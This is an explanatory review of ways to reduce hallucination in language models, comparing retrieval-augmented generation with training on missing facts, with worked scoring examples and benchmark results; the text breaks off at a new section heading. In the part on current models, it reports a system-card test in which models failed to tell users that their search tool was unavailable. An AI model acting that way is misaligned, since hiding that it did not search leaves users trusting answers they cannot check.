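# Retrieval and training on missing knowledge as ways to reduce hallucination in language models

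## What hallucination is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a very large collection of documents through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the documents. The resulting model can answer many questions about history, law or chemistry correctly, but some of its answers are fluent, specific and false. Researchers use the term hallucination for a confident statement that is false or unsupported. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles.

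Proposals for reducing hallucination fall broadly into three groups. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The second approach identifies facts the model lacks and trains it on them. This is a form of knowledge injection, which is further training meant to store new facts in the model's weights. The third trains the model only on what it already knows and teaches it to decline other questions, which researchers call abstention. Supporters of each approach can cite experiments in which it reduced hallucination, but they do not always define that reduction in the same way.

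### Contradicting the world and contradicting a text

A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can state from its weights alone. Researchers test it closed-book, by giving the model only a question. In an open-book test, the input also contains supporting text. The distinction matters most for knowledge-intensive tasks, such as writing a stranger's biography, which require a model to recall and combine facts from a source like Wikipedia or the web. Summarising an article that the user has pasted in is mostly not knowledge-intensive.

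*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A model makes a factuality error when it contradicts facts about the world, such as by giving Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Faithfulness errors are departures from a text in the model's input. For example, a model might read a passage about plastic harming marine life and then list "disrupts recycling efforts in cities" among the harms. This departs from the passage whether or not plastic disrupts recycling.

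An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the source text, or the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" is correct but unfaithful to the document. The paper also defines hallucination more narrowly than most, as output that conflicts with the training data or the input. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. The broader definition seems more useful for studying missing knowledge, since the user gets a false answer either way. The distinction between correctness and faithfulness still matters for retrieval, because supplying a passage lowers the risk that the model invents a fact but creates a new risk that it misreads the passage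 or repeats its mistakes.

### Why rare facts go missing

Whether a model can state a fact depends heavily on how many training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. They then compared this count with the model's closed-book accuracy. The count is a crude measure, since only about 60% of the 300 such documents they checked by hand held the answer or something relevant to it. Even so, BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly ten documents matched and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

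Two checks count against the idea that models do worse on rare facts just because those questions are harder. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas models did worst on them. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without them. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had once had many relevant documents. It had little room to drop on questions about rare facts, because the original model also did badly on those.

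*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found the same trend using a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly views of the Wikipedia page on a question's subject. Its test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, which the researchers generated from 16 types of relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) built a similar test set, EntityQuestions, from 24 Wikidata relations and up to 1,000 facts for each, with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The researchers wanted to test search systems, but the questions work equally well closed-book.

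When a language model lacks a fact, it usually invents one instead of leaving a gap. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from concepts that do not exist, found that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare real ones. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect any model to invent some facts just after pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the rest of its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound applies to models that imitate their training text well. It would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know", but such a model would be useless as a model of language.

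Knowledge that seems missing from the largest current models may be stored in them but not recalled. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the fact. Then they asked ordinary questions about the same fact, in two phrasings and in both directions (which band played its first gig at this club, and where did this band play its first gig). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning before answering and 11–12% with it. Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed, but among encoded facts it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones.

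Small models lack many facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Wikipedia is also a favourable case because developers train on it heavily, whereas a company's internal manual may not be in any model's weights. Recall gets harder when a question has more than one documented answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts with several documented answers. Open models under 10 billion parameters gave the complete set about 5% of the time, compared with 52% for the best model above a trillion.

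Experimenters usually ask a model about a fact several times before training, and treat the fact as unknown if the model fails to state it or states it inconsistently. This test doesn't distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it has stored but didn't recall when asked. A model might need many varied documents to learn a fact it lacks, but much less data to make a stored one accessible.

### How developers change a trained model

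Continued pretraining is more next-word training on documents, without any question-and-answer format. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on another 20 billion tokens (word pieces) of text generated from Wikipedia. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers to given prompts, and is a main step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. It can use very little data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned on 3,468 examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy used as a reference. Researchers test on held-out questions, which they keep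 out of training, to see whether any of these methods taught the model more than the training examples themselves.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The model then uses W + BA in place of a table of weights W, where BA is the product of two thin tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. If the shorter side of B and A, called the rank, is 16, the two tables together have about 131,000.

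Some training methods also need a measure of how much two predictions differ. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" one model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, while another gives each 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the first prediction, P, from the second, Q, is the sum over possible next words of P × ln(P/Q). Here that is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero only when the predictions agree. It isn't a true distance, because swapping the two predictions gives a different value, about 0.51. Training a model to reduce the divergence makes its predictions more like another model's. For example, a model can be trained to predict without a document what it would predict with the document in its input.

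### Counting errors when a model may decline

SimpleQA is a widely used closed-book test of short facts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They collected 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The set is hard because they kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong. They estimate that around 3% of the questions are flawed. Before their extra training, the two models of Wang and colleagues scored about 4% and 6% on SimpleQA, compared with 23% and 29% on PopQA.

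A grading model marks each SimpleQA response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the tested model gets right, while accuracy among attempted questions excludes those it did not attempt. Wei and colleagues' F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define two other scores for *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions. The net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, and the "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.

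Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gets 420 right and 380 wrong, declining the other 200. Method A adds knowledge, which corrects 100 of the wrong answers. Method B instead makes the model abstain more often, which turns 200 of the wrong answers into refusals.

| | Before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 420 / 380 / 200 | 520 / 280 / 200 | 420 / 180 / 400 |
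| Accuracy | 42% | 52% | 42% |
| Share of wrong answers | 38% | 28% | 18% |
| Accuracy among attempted | 52.5% | 65% | 70% |
| F-score | 46.7% | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 65.5% | 58.3% | 31.0% |
| Net score | 4 | 24 | 24 |

Both methods reduce hallucination, but only A adds to the model's knowledge. With B, the model scores better on the questions it attempts, but still can't answer any that it couldn't answer before.

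A and B tie on net score because a wrong answer loses exactly one point. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty, p, to suit the use. A then scores 520 − 280p and B scores 420 − 180p, so A wins when p is below 1 and B wins when it is above 1. At p = 9, a model must get nine in ten attempted answers right to break even. Both models score well below zero, so a model that declined every question would beat them. Pub quizzes and questions about drug doses need different penalties, and I doubt any single score could serve both.

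Method B is also idealised, because it never refuses a question the model would have got right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports real results for two models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right. Yet the older model still ranks first on plain accuracy, which is why OpenAI criticises accuracy-only tests for rewarding guesses.

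Scores that favour caution can instead rank a model highly for declining to answer. When Jackson and colleagues published their test, a model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0 and come fourth out of 36. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard. Which of the strongest models ranks first still depends on the measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score (54). The best net score in the 2025 paper was 4.8, before the easiest questions were removed.

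A long answer can mix true and false claims, so each claim needs to be checked separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each response into short single-fact claims, computes the share that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports, and averages that share over the prompts the model answers. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies, and its score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. The measure ignores omissions, so a short, safe biography can outscore a full one.

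Becker and colleagues changed the scoring to count a refusal as fully supported. On 500 biographies, their ordinary fine-tuned model refused 4 times and scored 34%. A version they trained to stay within its knowledge refused 252 times and scored 76%, though only 56% of the claims in its answers had support. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy on when to answer, and caution against reading it as better factual writing at equal coverage.

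## The case for retrieving evidence when a question is asked

The cautious model that Becker and colleagues trained declined about half of its 500 biographies. Supporters of retrieval see most such refusals as unnecessary, because someone has usually written the missing facts down. A system can look them up when the question arrives and give the model a text to read. The model then only needs to understand a paragraph, which language models do much better than recalling an obscure date.

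### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, with Wikipedia as the collection. They cut every article into 100-word passages, 21 million in total. Short passages let the search pick out one relevant paragraph, and several can fit in the model's input. But cutting can also separate a fact from its subject. A passage that begins "He was born in 1977" is of little use if the man's name is in the previous passage.

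Before the cutting, someone has to turn web pages into plain text, and how they do it matters a lot. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, two versions of Wikipedia from June 2025. The model answered 59% of SimpleQA questions with a popular public version and 69% with one the researchers extracted themselves. The public versions often lack tables, bullet points and the fact boxes beside articles.

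Suppose a user asks when the French footballer Thierry Henry was born. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words like "Thierry" more weight than common ones like "when". The standard scoring rule, BM25, needs no training. Keyword search handles unusual names well but can miss a passage that expresses the same idea in different words.

Embedding search is better than keyword search at matching meaning. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer stores these lists in an index. When a user asks a question, another encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The system then looks for the passages whose lists have the highest dot product with the question's list, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In Lewis and colleagues'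 tests, embedding search was 44% accurate on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, compared with 32% for BM25, a keyword search method. BM25 did slightly better at checking claims about named people and things. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results.

Embedding search is fast because the system encodes every passage before it sees the question, but this makes the comparison coarse. A reranker is a slower model that takes the question and one passage together and scores how well they match. Running a reranker on millions of passages would take too long, so the system uses it only on the top results from the embedding search. Fang and colleagues reranked the top 100, which raised Llama's SimpleQA accuracy from 65.7% to 74.0%.

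Finally, the system adds the best passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates an answer without any change to its weights.

### The formula

Lewis and colleagues describe the whole process as a probability. If x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage, then

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the passages that the search ranks highest, usually five or ten in their experiments. The first term, p(z|x), is the probability that the search assigns to passage z for this question. It comes from the dot products: the system raises e to the power of each one, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The second term, p(y|x, z), is the probability that the model gives answer y when its input contains both the question and that passage. The sign ≈ is there because the sum leaves out the millions of passages with low scores.

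Suppose the search returns three passages with dot products of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. Their probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first passage is the opening of Henry's biography, and the model gives "1977" a probability of 0.9 when it uses that passage. The second covers his coaching career and yields 0.5. The third is about a different Henry and yields 0.1. The overall probability of "1977" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70.

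The formula also explains how the search can improve without anyone labelling the right passage. Training makes the known correct answer more probable. The biography supplies 0.54 of the 0.70, or 77%, but the search gave it a probability of only 60%, so training raises its score. The other two passages supply a smaller share than the search gave them, so their scores fall. Lewis and colleagues updated the question encoder and the answering model this way but left the passage embeddings fixed, since recomputing 21 million of them takes a lot of computation. They started with encoders from an earlier system that had already learned to find passages containing answers.

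In a second version of the method, the model can draw on a different passage for each word. When it wrote about Hemingway, one passage had the most influence as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the passages hardly mattered, because the model could complete the title from its weights. Retrieval can therefore also prompt a model to recall what it has already learned, which could help with the facts that Calderon and colleagues found stored in large models but hard to recall.

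Most current systems put several passages into one input, and the model weighs them as it writes. They don't compute this sum, but they still find passages and read them in separate steps.

### Why reading cuts errors

Kandpal and colleagues found that models answering without retrieval do badly on facts that few training documents mention. With retrieval, one good passage can be enough, because extracting a fact from a paragraph about an obscure footballer is about as easy as extracting one from a paragraph about a famous footballer.

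Suppose a search finds the right passage for 80% of questions, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has that passage and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Its accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If the model would also have answered 20% of all questions correctly without retrieval, then retrieval cuts its wrong answers from 80% to 24% of questions, assuming it answers every one.

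The same calculation shows where further work would help most. Raising the search rate from 80% to 90% adds 7 points, and raising the reading rate from 90% to 100% adds 8. Teaching the model more facts, so that it gets 30% right instead of 20% when the search fails, adds only 2 points, because those failures are only a fifth of the questions. This is probably the best argument for improving search before training the model on more facts. The argument is weaker where search is poor. If the search found the right passage only 30% of the time, the same extra facts would add 7 points.

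### The early experiments

Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system, which used the 400-million-parameter model BART-large to write its answers, answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly. T5-11B, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters, answered 34.5%. People also compared 452 pairs of short texts about given subjects, one written by the retrieval system and one by BART alone. They judged the retrieval system's text more factual in 43% of pairs and BART's in 7%.

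Conversation is harder than question answering, because the system has to work out from several turns of chat what to look up. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) trained models on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of 22,311 conversations in which one of the two people could consult Wikipedia. They tested the models on 58 topics that the training conversations had not covered. Researchers from their lab judged a sample of 100 responses, counting any that contained a false statement as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 68.2% for BART without retrieval and between 7.9% and 21.5% for eight versions with it. In one conversation, BART gave Thierry Henry's birth year as 1931 and described him as having played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval correctly gave 1977 and described him as French.

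The sample is small, and the judges could probably tell which systems used retrieval, because they saw the retrieved passage next to the response. Still, the gap seems too large for bias alone to explain. Retrieval also helped on an automatic measure, for which Shuster and colleagues counted how many words each response shared with the Wikipedia text that the human speaker had used. When the topics were new rather than familiar, this score was 14% lower for BART and 8% lower for a version with retrieval. Adding more text didn't always help. When the system with the lowest hallucination rate received 25 passages instead of five, its rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%.

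*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested whether retrieval helps most with obscure subjects by giving each model a single paragraph from Wikipedia. Across PopQA, retrieval raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy by 7 points, to about 41%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and retrieval beat the much larger GPT-3 without it. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better from memory.

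The researchers also recorded how often the paragraph contained the correct answer, so the calculation can be repeated with measured values. The search found such a paragraph for only 42% of questions. GPT-3 got about 84% of those right, compared with 51% from memory. On the remaining 58%, it got about 10% right, compared with 22% from memory, so paragraphs without the answer made it less accurate. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × 0.10, or 41%. The 84% was already close to the 90% in the example, and the weak part was the search. If the search had succeeded 80% of the time with the other rates unchanged, overall accuracy would have been about 69%.

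Based on these results, the researchers retrieved text only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. Their best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above any system that treated all questions alike. Skipping retrieval for popular subjects also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3, because longer inputs are more expensive and take more time to process. The strongest case for retrieval therefore doesn't require a search for every question.

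### Searching text the model has already read

Retrieval can improve a model's answers even when the model searches the same collection that its training text came from. Fang and colleagues trained five models, from 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, and tested each with and without this kind of retrieval. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, retrieval raised the smallest model's score from 48.7% to 60.6% and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%.

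To put these gains on a common scale, the researchers fitted a curve to the models' accuracy without retrieval as training computation increased. From it they estimated how much computation each model would have needed to match its own score with retrieval. On average, the models would have needed 4.9 times as much. The figure was highest for the second-smallest model, at 7.2 times, and fell to 2.9 for the largest. Frontier developers train their models with far more computation than these runs used, so the benefit for their models on this kind of exam may be smaller still.

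The smaller models trained on only a fraction of the collection, and part of the gain could have come from documents they had not seen. So the researchers repeated the test with the smallest model, retrieving from exactly the text it had trained on. It still scored 58.6% on MMLU, keeping most of the improvement. On SimpleQA it scored 33.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model with far more training, scored 1.5% without retrieval. Removing documents that shared long strings of words with the MMLU exam made little difference, so copied questions don't explain that result either.

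Training on a document therefore leaves the model unable to use much of its content. The experiment can't distinguish facts the model never stored from facts it stored but couldn't recall, because a retrieved passage fixes both problems. For models as small as these, Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that many facts were never stored. Retrieval may also do more than supply facts. It was equivalent to 6.2 times the computation in science and mathematics but only 2.5 times in the humanities, a difference that would be odd if retrieval only looked things up. Fang and colleagues suggest that the longer input may give the model extra processing as well as storage.

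More training text helps but leaves gaps. The Russian company Yandex trained the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) on 17.5 trillion tokens, about 11 times as many as Fang and colleagues' largest run. Without search, the model answered 68% of a set of demanding Russian factual questions and 50% of a set on law. Supporters of training can argue from the same evidence that if so much usable information remains in text developers already have, a better training method might get more of it into the weights.

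### Current models with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison on strong models. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge opened the sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge instead counted responses that contained an invented package or function. The table gives hallucination rates.

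| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2. The gains were largest for research papers and medical guidelines, where the answer depends on the details of a particular document. In two of the eight comparisons, the rate rose slightly. The test puts models without search at a disadvantage because they must cite from memory, and a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. The rate therefore reflects both how often answers are false and how well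 users can check them.

Search nearly solves the problem for short questions with one answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, which is close to the highest achievable score because some questions are flawed. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often declined to answer, got 22% without search.

Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models on FACTS, a group of factuality tests. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, GPT-5 56% and Claude Opus 4.5 31%. With search, on a separate set of questions, they scored 84%, 78% and 73%. Because the questions differ, the scores only roughly measure how much search helped, but the gap between Gemini and Claude fell from about 45 points to 11.

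Models may already know enough about topics that the web covers thoroughly. On LongFact, which tests long answers on such topics, Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 family's error rate at around 1% even without browsing. With browsing, the rate for gpt-5-thinking was 0.7% on one half of the test and 0.8% on the other, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

Everyday use falls between these tests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims were incorrect for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for the older o3. Both models could browse, so the difference must come from something other than access to browsing, such as better reading or better judgement about when to search.

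All these models are now several releases old, and the newest ones are harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where users had flagged a factual error, but it does not separate results with search from results without it. Users who rely on search also need to know when a model hasn't searched. The card describes a test in which the search tool is unavailable for a task that would normally need it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

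### Updating, citing and deleting

Retrieval also makes knowledge easier to maintain, because replacing the documents a system searches can update its answers without further training. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was 12% or lower.

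A company can adapt a system to its own data in the same way. Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tool for the software company ServiceNow that turns a plain request into an automated workflow. Customers can add their own steps, so no model could learn all the step names in advance, and training a separate model for each customer might cost too much. Without retrieval, 14% of the steps and 21% of the database tables that their 7-billion-parameter model produced did not exist. When a search supplied lists of real steps and tables, these rates fell to 2% and 4%.

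They then tried the tool on workflows from other deployments without retraining it. In one deployment, 76% of the steps were absent from the training data, yet the model invented only 2% of the steps it used, though it invented 15% of the tables.

Citations give users a way to catch the errors that remain. A model without search can also cite sources, but only from memory. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, references failed for 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims without search and 7% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the figures were 28% and 6%. With search, the cited source was usually real, but it didn't support the claim in 30% of Claude's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that one cause is that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open. Even so, a reader can discover the mistake by following a real link, which a false statement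 from memory doesn't provide.

An organisation may need to delete a document that turns out to be wrong, private or under someone else's copyright. Lewis and colleagues point out that people can read and edit an index, since it consists of ordinary text. Once the organisation removes the document from the index, the system will no longer retrieve it. Removing a fact from a model's weights takes more training, and it is hard to check that the fact has gone. But editing the index doesn't affect anything the model learned in pretraining, so deletion is most reliable for material that never entered the training data, such as a company's internal manuals.

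## The case for training a model on what it does not know

Retrieval does not change a model's weights. A system that looks up Thierry Henry's birth date today must look it up again tomorrow, and without its search tool it goes back to making one up. Training the model on the date instead stores it in the weights, so the model can state it in any later conversation.

Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko (2024) argue in *Into the Unknown* that a model that answers a simple question falsely has often never learned the fact. Their example is a model with training data from before the 2024 Olympics, which cannot know who won the men's singles badminton there. Retrieval can supply the missing fact for that question, but the rest of the model's knowledge still becomes outdated. In their view, finding the gaps and training on the answers fills them permanently. The training should cover only the gaps, because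 training on facts the model already knows wastes computation. Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* that training on known facts can also damage what the model has learned elsewhere, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

Storing facts in the weights also has practical benefits. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's technical report, points out that many requests need several facts at once. Each extra search adds delay and may add irrelevant text. Knowledge of a field also helps a model write good search queries. For example, a model can't look up a drug's interactions by name if it has never come across the drug.

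### Whether a wrong answer means a missing fact

The claim that errors indicate missing knowledge looks weakest for the largest models. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to facts it had stored but failed to recall. When models built to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of such facts, but at most about 20% of facts they had not stored.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave 16 open models just the first token of the correct answer. When the answer was longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English tests, while random or wrong openings did not help. Some of those corrections may be good guesses, since the first few letters of a name rule out most alternatives, but guessing probably doesn't explain all of them.

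The proposal still has merit. Training on a question that a model gets wrong may make a stored fact easier to recall, and the user benefits whether the model learns the fact or just gets better at recalling it. But a successful experiment doesn't prove that the model learned something new. The argument for training on missing knowledge applies more directly to small models, which actually lack many facts, and most experiments on gap-finding use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

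### A model that tests itself

Ferdinan and colleagues wanted a model to find gaps in its own knowledge with little human help. The model writes questions, a program checks which ones the model can't answer reliably, a stronger source supplies the answers, and the model trains on them. The loop can in principle repeat, but they ran it only once.

Getting a model to write questions it can't answer can be difficult. One method prompts the model to suggest topics and then write a question it can't answer. Intel's tuned version of the open model Mistral-7B hallucinated on only 4% of the questions it wrote this way. Another method turns a large list of topics into embeddings, picks a random point among them, and prompts the model to write a question about the nearest topics, which raised the rate to 18%. For Mistral's own version, which the researchers went on to train, the two methods produced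 similar rates of 29% and 31%.

Ferdinan and colleagues use inconsistency to decide whether a question x is unknown to a model, on the assumption that a model repeats a fact it has learned but guesses differently each time when it hasn't. The model first gives a main answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, then answers ten more times with some randomness. A separate small model, which specialises in judging whether one statement contradicts another, compares the main answer with each of the ten samples. The score, h(x), runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete contradiction. If four samples repeated the main answer and six contradicted it, and the judging model was certain every time, h(x) would be 0.6. The method treats a question as unknown if it scores 0.5 or more.

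Mistral-7B wrote 3,000 questions, of which 930 passed this threshold and 922 of those were distinct. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered them, and the researchers checked the quality of its answers by hand. GPT-4o also compared these answers with Mistral's original ones and found that 639 differed. In the other 283 cases, Mistral had given much the same answer despite its inconsistency. So in nearly a third of the supposed gaps, Mistral was unsure of something it could get right.

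The researchers then used DPO to train a LoRA adapter on pairs of better and worse answers, making three passes over the pairs, and merged the adapter into the model. The pairs ranked GPT-4o's answer above Mistral's for the 639 real gaps, and Mistral's answer above a bare dash for the 283 unsure cases. They repeated the experiment with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, using questions it had written itself.

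| | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Phi-3-mini before | Phi-3-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency score, h(x) | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Judged correctness | 19% | 30% | 39% | 39% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 12.0 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 |

GPT-4o graded the answers for correctness and gave half credit for partly correct ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

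The first two rows come from the same questions the models trained on, so they can't show whether the training helped with anything else. Even on those questions, Mistral earned only 30% of the available credit after three passes over the right answers.

For Phi-3-mini, it is hard to accept Ferdinan and colleagues' description of the fall in h(x) as a large reduction in hallucination. The model's inconsistency score roughly halved but its correctness stayed at 39%, so it had mostly become more consistent in its answers, including wrong ones. That could leave users worse off, because asking the same question twice would no longer reveal a guess. A program can also score well on this measure without being truthful. The paper's baseline, a dummy program that returns the same fixed text whenever it gets the same prompt, has a measured hallucination rate of zero.

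The evidence on forgetting is mixed. Ferdinan and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting didn't happen, and both Mistral and Phi-3-mini did slightly better on a set of 1,000 general instructions. But perplexity rose by 9% for Mistral and 37% for Phi-3-mini. The researchers call the increase small and found no decline when they read Phi-3-mini's responses, though 37% seems a lot for one short round of training.

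### Errors that a model repeats

Checking for inconsistency also misses errors that a model repeats each time it is asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. In Qwen and Llama models ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

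The researchers tested a detector that, like h(x), relies on disagreement between samples. They measured how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, the detector scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The failure on self-consistent errors follows partly from their definition, since there is no disagreement to detect. The trend with size is more worrying, because it means a gap-finder of this kind will miss a growing share of the errors as models improve.

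These may also be the errors that do the most harm. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) contrasts two versions of Llama 3 that make the same mistake on a medical question. One repeats it every time, which spreads misinformation and gives a careful user no sign of doubt. Ferdinan and colleagues acknowledge that if a falsehood appeared often enough in the training data, the model will repeat it consistently and their loop will classify it as something the model knows.

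When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, so comparing their answers should expose most of these errors. The comparison can't show which model is right, but a document often can.

### Comparing answers with and without a document

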